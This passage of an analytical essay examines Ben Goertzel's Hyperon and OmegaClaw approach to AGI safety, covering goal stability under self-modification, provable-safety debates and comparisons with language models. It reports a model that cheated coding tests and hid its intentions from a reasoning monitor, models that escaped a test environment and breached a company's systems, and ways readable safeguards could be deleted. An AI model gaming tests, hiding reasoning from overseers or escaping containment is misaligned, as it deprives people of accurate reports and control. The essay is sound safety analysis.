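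The advice makes sense if the contraction holds only locally. Suppose it holds within a radius of 0.5 around a good resting point. With the same c and ε, one update brings an agent at the edge of that region to within 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.42 of the centre, so ordinary updates cannot carry it out. An agent that starts outside the region may settle somewhere else, so the starting goals matter again. But a large enough change could still push an agent out of the region, and a rewrite of its motivational code might be that large. Developers would need to know where the good resting point is and how far its basin extends, and the metagoals paper gives no way to find out. It also lists the existence of several stable states as one of the ways its argument could fail.

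Goertzel also concludes too quickly that if systems follow the metagoal, the differences between any two of them will shrink on average (contraction). A kind agent and a cruel agent could each make smaller and smaller changes and end up close to where they began, no nearer to each other. This undermines his argument for a single resting point. It helps anyone who starts with the kind agent, though, because the shrinking changes protect its goals even without contraction.

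Each turn moves Mikeda and Goertzel's agents only part of the way to their new state. This limit slows change, but it doesn't make the agents contract. If the rest of the process doubled the difference between two agents, and the limit let through a tenth of each change, the difference could still grow by 10% a turn, reaching 2.6 times its original size after ten turns. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not completed the mathematical link between their scoring rule and the contraction condition.

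### The gap at human level

Goertzel told Shapira that he had convinced himself mathematically that an AGI above some threshold of ability could, with high probability, keep beneficial goals while modifying itself. He could not show this for an AGI that was "just barely human-level intelligent". A superintelligence might simulate how a proposed rewrite would affect itself and the world before making it, but a system of roughly human ability could not do this nearly as well.

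Goertzel also thinks the early stage is the most dangerous, because he expects a human-level AGI to become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months. Shapira replied that the first versions might change until they stabilised on something horrible. A proof about superintelligence wouldn't help then, because the stable goals would be the wrong ones. Goertzel said the main obstacle to a proof for early systems is that nobody has a workable formal model of the human world. He expects progress to come from a mix of theory and experiment, though he finds this intellectually unsatisfying.

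The experiments have begun with OmegaClaw, an agent that can rewrite its own code during a conversation when a user suggests it, for instance to improve its memory. Goertzel said that the agents sometimes misread what a user wanted and did "the wrong dumb thing". Occasionally an agent changed its code so badly that it disabled itself. His team then had the agent clone itself and test changes on the clone first.

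Testing a change on a clone can show whether it breaks the agent. It is less likely to reveal a change in values, because an agent that has stopped caring about permission can still run perfectly well. To detect that, the team would have to give the clone requests that test its values and have someone other than the agent judge the results. The results could also depend on internet access, from which Goertzel said OmegaClaw gains a lot. He remarked that a comparable system confined to a box with limited data is much less interesting. A clone without internet access might pass a test only because it had few opportunities to do harm.

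Self-modification can also be an attempt at moral improvement. Goertzel describes how the agent Max prompted him to write a mathematical paper on honesty in highly intelligent agents, then applied the paper to its own past behaviour and modified itself in response. This is an encouraging sign that an agent can connect an abstract principle with its own conduct, but a persuasive bad paper might have changed Max too.

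None of these agents had the full goal system that Goertzel wants. He told Shapira that his team would add it by the end of the summer of 2026 and start experimenting with it in the autumn. Hyperon's *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* links to public code and documentation for MetaMo, but no test of the full goal system in OmegaClaw seems to have been published by early December.

In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel proposes a more demanding standard for having a goal. Under this standard, a system "possesses" a goal if, after someone deletes the explicit record of it, the system's other processes regenerate a similar goal that again controls its behaviour. He thinks OmegaClaw agents can possess goals in this sense, because a goal they pursue spreads through their long-term memory. Developers could test this by deleting a goal from a clone and watching what the clone does.

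If the system regenerated any goal it lost, a compassionate goal would be well protected against accidents, but a harmful one would be just as hard to remove. That would undermine one of the main attractions of storing goals explicitly, which is the ability to find and delete bad ones. Goertzel's programme needs goals that survive the system's own mistakes but that people can still correct. Regeneration alone doesn't meet both needs, because it would restore a goal whether a mistake or a person had removed it.

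### The dispute over proof

Goertzel's critics have long wanted firmer assurances before anyone builds an AGI. In 2010 he gave the name "Scary Idea" to a view he attributed to the Singularity Institute: that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe would very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but saw no good argument that it probably would. As he reconstructed it, the case had four premises:

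- A mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them could soon go badly wrong.
- An AGI that reached a certain level would probably improve itself very rapidly.
- Unless its design was provably friendly, such an AGI would probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible but was much more doubtful of the others. He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. A proof about a physical machine depends on current physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected, too, that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He proposed building early AGIs, studying their ethics and abilities, and then deciding whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch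 over humanity.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, took up the argument in 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Goertzel replied in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* that in his own case, as in Muehlhauser's, "reason is far weaker than intuition." He had a strong intuition that a properly raised OpenCog system would be benevolent, but he could fully argue only that it "might" be.

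*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) later made the case for proof more specific. It proposes combining a mathematical model of how an AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Goertzel responded in May 2024 with an essay, *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. The proposal partly answers his objection about physics, because it states the model on which the guarantee depends. His objection about friendliness is harder to answer, because someone still has to specify which effects are acceptable.

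Writing the proofs is becoming easier. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could produce formally verified code in the programming languages Dafny, Rust and Lean with success rates of 82%, 44% and 27%, and AI has become much better at machine-checked proof since then. His team was using the method on the messaging app Signal, and engineers can specify fairly precisely what a messaging app should do. The debate with Shapira suggests that Goertzel now sees the problem in much the same place. He said that even LLMs are good at helping to formalise and prove things, but that the model of the human world is missing.

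### Would intelligence favour good goals?

A proof would matter less if intelligent systems tended towards good goals anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which implies that nobody can count on such a tendency. One of his examples is a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi.

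Goertzel replied that the thesis may be true but that only likely combinations of intelligence and goals matter. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in practice a system's intelligence affects which goals it is likely to have. He thought a superintelligence would be unlikely to have a goal as simple as calculating pi. A reader of the dialogue objected that pi was a bad example, since some people already devote much of their lives to calculating it and build supercomputers to do so.

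Goertzel had called it a stupid goal to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser asked him why a machine with this goal would give it up, when doing so would mean fewer Mickey Mouses. Goertzel answered that explicit goals take a lot of computation to pursue, so other processes would partly drive any real system and might make it drift away from such a goal. But drift could also carry a system away from compassion, so Goertzel would need a reason to think it favours good goals before relying on it. In 2026 he told Shapira that he had tried to convince himself that a nasty superintelligence would become compassionate, but hadn't "quite managed to yet".

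Muehlhauser's argument can support Goertzel's case. If a capable agent resists changes that would defeat its goals, a compassionate agent has a reason to protect its compassion. Builders would still have to get the compassion right first, since the agent would protect a slightly wrong version just as firmly.

Shapira separated three claims: that an extremely intelligent AI with terrible values is possible, that such AIs make up a large share of possible AIs, and that people will build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true and was less sure of the second. He said the third was the one to care about, and Shapira agreed. So the two men disagreed more about how hard it is to build an AI with good values than about the orthogonality thesis itself, even though Goertzel called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading".

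They also disagreed about what a superintelligence would do with its power. Shapira expects AIs to become rapidly better at achieving goals, and since everyone shares one world, one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this picture "childish" and doubted that a superintelligence would care much about winning. He compared himself to a father who could beat his five-year-old daughter at all her playground games but has other things to do. The comparison assumes that the superintelligence cares about people. One that didn't could harm them without trying to beat them, as a developer harms animals by clearing the forest they live in.

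Goertzel thinks an AGI can learn to care through its upbringing. He said you could raise a child to be a vicious killer or to be warm and loving, and that the second approach often works, though it isn't guaranteed to. He has raised three children to adulthood and thinks they are nice people. Shapira answered that it's hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was built in, and said that an AGI would need the right motivational architecture and initial goals before anyone could raise it well. He considered this a major engineering task, comparable to building a laptop or a bridge. Parents, however, start with a child who already has the capacity for compassion and cannot rewrite its own brain.

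## Is scaling language models the more dangerous route?

Goertzel claims only that his design is more likely to be safe than scaled-up LLMs, which could be true even with unproven goals and fallible records. His case therefore also depends on how capable scaled-up LLMs can become, how well people can interpret their workings, and what goals training gives them.

### Can language models get there?

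Goertzel has doubted LLMs since they became famous. In January 2023 he summed up ChatGPT's progress towards human-level AGI as "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit". Later that year, in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) argued in detail that LLMs hallucinated, barely connected words to the world, and modelled the world and other minds poorly. He also said they struggled with long chains of reasoning, produced banal work and had little autonomy.

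Goertzel expected LLMs' individual abilities to improve, so he based his case on the idea that LLMs are "closed-scope", meaning limited to the kinds of task that people had already demonstrated on the internet when the models were trained. That is more than any one person can do, but people also invent new kinds of task, including many that nobody could do a century ago. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, he argued that a network trained on all music up to 1900 would never invent jazz or hip hop. If asked to combine West African rhythm with classical music, it might set a Bach fugue to a West African beat.

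By 2026 Goertzel's list of LLM weaknesses was shorter. He told Shapira that LLMs were already good at mathematics, programming and engineering, but poor at grounding their reasoning in reality, at several kinds of memory and at creativity. They also could not keep learning. Developers freeze a network's weights before releasing it because further training tends to erase what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

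Results from later that year count against parts of this list. Goertzel leads the AGI Society, whose *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined statements by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had arrived, or was arriving, with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The evidence most relevant to his argument is Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

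The 37-point gap suggests that memory matters as much as Goertzel says, but an adapter closed the gap without a new cognitive architecture. The games also directly test whether a model can cope with something new, and a model that learns their rules in fewer moves than people need hardly seems closed in scope. The society pointed out that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. ARC Prize, which runs the games, likewise warns that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model is AGI.

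In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. The communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic of LLMs, called the result amazing, but in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and wrote that nobody had yet drawn general lessons about mathematics from it. When OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, mathematicians similarly told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that the solution taught them little.

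Goertzel doesn't seem to have responded to the Riemann proof by early December. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for 167 years, so this one surely took some creativity, even if part of it was Alpöge's. Goertzel could still say that LLMs solve problems without inventing new ways of thinking, but a system doesn't have to invent them to be dangerous.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has lost patience with this kind of reply. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years ago, sceptics said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both have now happened, and some sceptics ask for a further sign. This criticism applies only partly to Goertzel. He stopped treating mathematical reasoning as a weakness, but he still lists creativity as one, and creativity is much harder to test.

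The complaint about autonomy is also weaker than it was. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that the best models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, succeeding about half the time. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's tests use goals that someone else has set, so a model could do very well without having any goals of its own, but most kinds of danger don't require a model to have its own goals.

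### Why it matters who arrives first

A safer design helps little if someone else builds a dangerous AGI first. Shapira asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would halve the time every research group needed for its next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway".

Suppose Hyperon needs four years to build AGI and the big companies need six. Doubling everyone's speed cuts those times to two and three years. Goertzel still gets there first, but his lead falls from two years to one, so he has half as long to raise and test his AGI before a rival appears. If the companies are ahead instead, doubling everyone's speed only brings about the outcome he fears sooner.

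The evidence of 2026 doesn't favour his forecast. His colleagues were still assembling Hyperon's full architecture, while LLMs had improved at most of the things he had said they were bad at. His safety case depends on LLMs stalling before they reach AGI, which he expects mainly because of their architecture, and that prediction has been getting harder to defend.

LLMs can also do great harm without becoming AGI. Goertzel told Shapira that buggy AI-written code could cause such harm if someone connected it to the most powerful weapons. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident disclosed in July 2026. The incident supports his view that the LLM route is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that his own route is safer,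 since OmegaClaw also relies on an LLM and he deliberately gives it internet access.

### What people can read in a language model

Researchers can now read parts of an LLM. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a version of Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that the network represented Texas internally before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Goertzel's symbolic records also need this kind of test. But the method captured only a fraction of the network's computation, and analysing a short prompt could take hours, whereas finding "Texas" in a symbolic store takes one query.

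The same study gives a reason to distrust what a model writes about itself. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. But inside the network, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

Many LLMs also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought is much easier to read than the weights. It can give useful warning of bad behaviour, but developers can make it less reliable through training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor the written reasoning of another that was being trained on coding tasks. The reasoning often revealed plans to cheat, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. When the researchers penalised such thoughts heavily,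 the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating, so the penalty seemed much more effective from the text alone than it was. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

This supports Goertzel's distrust of a system's own account of itself, but it doesn't show that symbolic records would be immune to the same problem. The trouble in OpenAI's experiment came from training on what people were using as evidence, and developers could make the same mistake with a motivational state. If they rewarded an agent for logs with no large legitimacy gaps, the LLM that estimates the gaps could learn to underestimate them, and the log would look better while the agent kept making improper downloads. Symbolic records have an advantage only if ordinary code writes them or developers keep them out of the reward.

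### Narrow rewards and learned values

In his essay, Goertzel contrasts Hyperon with systems that pursue narrow rewards, such as predicting the next token. But next-token prediction is only the first stage of an LLM's training. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Goertzel concedes in the same essay that training can influence how LLMs behave, which "hints that value learning is tractable". In his 2023 paper, he had already counted commonsense ethical reasoning among LLMs' surprising strengths.

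Goertzel's objection is more convincing when applied to the later training. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Because a computer can check a proof but nobody has a comparable check for compassion, training may improve a model's abilities much faster than its values. Hyperon would have the same problem if its builders tuned it on test results, though they could at least write compassion down as a goal.

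Giving an AI written rules may not achieve much. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Goertzel described *The Humanoids*, a science fiction novel by Jack Williamson in which people tell robots to serve them and guard them from harm. The robots take away power tools and drug anyone who is unhappy. Goertzel said that even a whole volume of logical rules would have loopholes, so an AI needs a feel for human values underneath its principles. He thinks it would get this from doing worthwhile things with people, as children do. He added that this would be true of both a huge logic engine and a huge neural network, because the rules in either would only guide a mass of activity that no programmer could predict.

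If he is right about that, Hyperon's safety would depend mostly on its upbringing, and less on explicit goals than his contrast with LLMs suggests. He could answer that his design could really grow up, unlike an LLM with frozen weights. To that end, he wants to train networks by predictive coding, an alternative to the standard method, so that the LLM inside an OmegaClaw agent could update its weights during use. But frozen weights are useful for safety because testers can examine a model and know that its users will get the same weights. An agent that updates its weights during use could change after passing its tests.

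Like Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods are a poor way to make a safe AGI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers grow neural networks instead of crafting them, and so cannot be sure what goals the finished system will have. Goertzel accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader replied under his essay that their claim covers only superintelligence built with something like current technologies, and that he broadly agreed with it.

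On this reading, Hyperon could be the kind of alternative the book allows for. But Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against anything based on roughly the present understanding of AI. That includes Hyperon, since Goertzel cannot yet prove that a human-level version would keep good goals. Goertzel disagrees with them about how much people need to understand AI before they build it.

### How different are the two routes?

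LLM companies have moved some way towards Goertzel's design. When the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became public by accident, he called it some 600,000 lines of "neural-symbolic hackery". Companies also give their models external memory and connect them to programs that run code or check proofs. Goertzel has also adopted part of the companies' approach, telling Shapira that OmegaClaw is "piggybacking on LLMs".

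In 2023 Goertzel proposed a test for whether such a hybrid still counts as an LLM system. It does if the LLM is the main part coordinating the others and interacting with the user. It stops counting as one when the LLM contributes less than half of the intelligence and no longer coordinates the other parts. OmegaClaw's LLM handles the dialogue and decides when to use the reasoning engines, which it uses lightly, so by this test OmegaClaw looks like an LLM system with an unusually good memory. The full Hyperon would not count as an LLM system, but nobody has built it.

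Moving the reasoning out of the network has a drawback, and a small project from 2026 gives some idea of it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network. They tried it on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series as Astra's games. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot uses a process modelled on evolution to search for short programs that reproduce the examples, and a person can read every step of the result.

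AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks. In February 2026, Google reported 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for its LLM Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. AlexNot is far cheaper, at 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger also combined it with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and the pair scored 31.53%. That is good evidence for combining the two approaches, as Goertzel wants to do, and Case and Danger do not want a return to purely symbolic AI either. But much of the higher score probably comes from the neural half, which nobody can read the way they can read AlexNot.

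AlexNot is a minimal experiment by two people, so it doesn't show the limit of what readable programs can do. For now, though, developers who insisted on full readability would give up most of the performance, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to do that.

### Who should own it

Goertzel also argued in his 2025 essay that decentralised development is "technically safer", because an AGI governed by thousands or millions of people is less likely to serve one group's narrow goals. This argument could apply to any architecture, since a public network could also run an open LLM.

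Goertzel developed the argument after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies in September 2026 to slow the improvement of their models. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) agreed that the risks are real and that developers are not taking enough care. But he wrote that in Amodei's call "sincere worry is thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest", and with elitism.

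He traces this to a general theory of evil, in which every mind balances a drive to protect its boundaries against a drive to outgrow them. Evil results when one drive gets out of control, usually in a struggle over scarce resources. Goertzel says this can happen to any person, company or country, and that it has happened to him. He therefore rejects the idea that the world is safe once AGI is in the right hands.

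The theory is a fair warning about Anthropic, and it also applies to Goertzel. He expects to win the race, and a cryptocurrency token tied to his projects had a market value of $541 million when he spoke to Shapira. His answer is to run AGI on a global network with no central owner, which would limit his own power along with everyone else's if it worked as planned.

The main objection to an open release, which Goertzel and Pitt had already conceded in 2012, is that it also helps people who want to do harm. Shapira said he could not picture how a balance of power would work if many separate groups had superhuman AI. Goertzel replied that superintelligences could exchange thoughts directly and would form a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, because cooperation solves more problems than conflict does. He conceded that a mindplex could also be malevolent. He worries more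 about the period just after the first human-level AGI. During that period, he would prefer that many groups around the world have their own AGIs than that Trump, Xi and Putin each control a powerful one.

But publishing the code would not keep AGI from those governments. They could copy it, run it on far more computers than a volunteer network is likely to have, and keep their improvements secret. Goertzel compares open AGI to open-source software, where outsiders find and fix flaws. That works when users want the fix, but someone who has deliberately removed a safeguard will not install an update that restores it.

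Hyperon's readability makes this problem worse. Anyone who can find the system's safeguards can change them, for example by lowering the weight on legitimacy or deleting the metagoal that slows changes to the system's goals. This might take a single edit, whereas people who want to strip the safeguards from an open LLM usually have to retrain it or find a prompt that gets around them.
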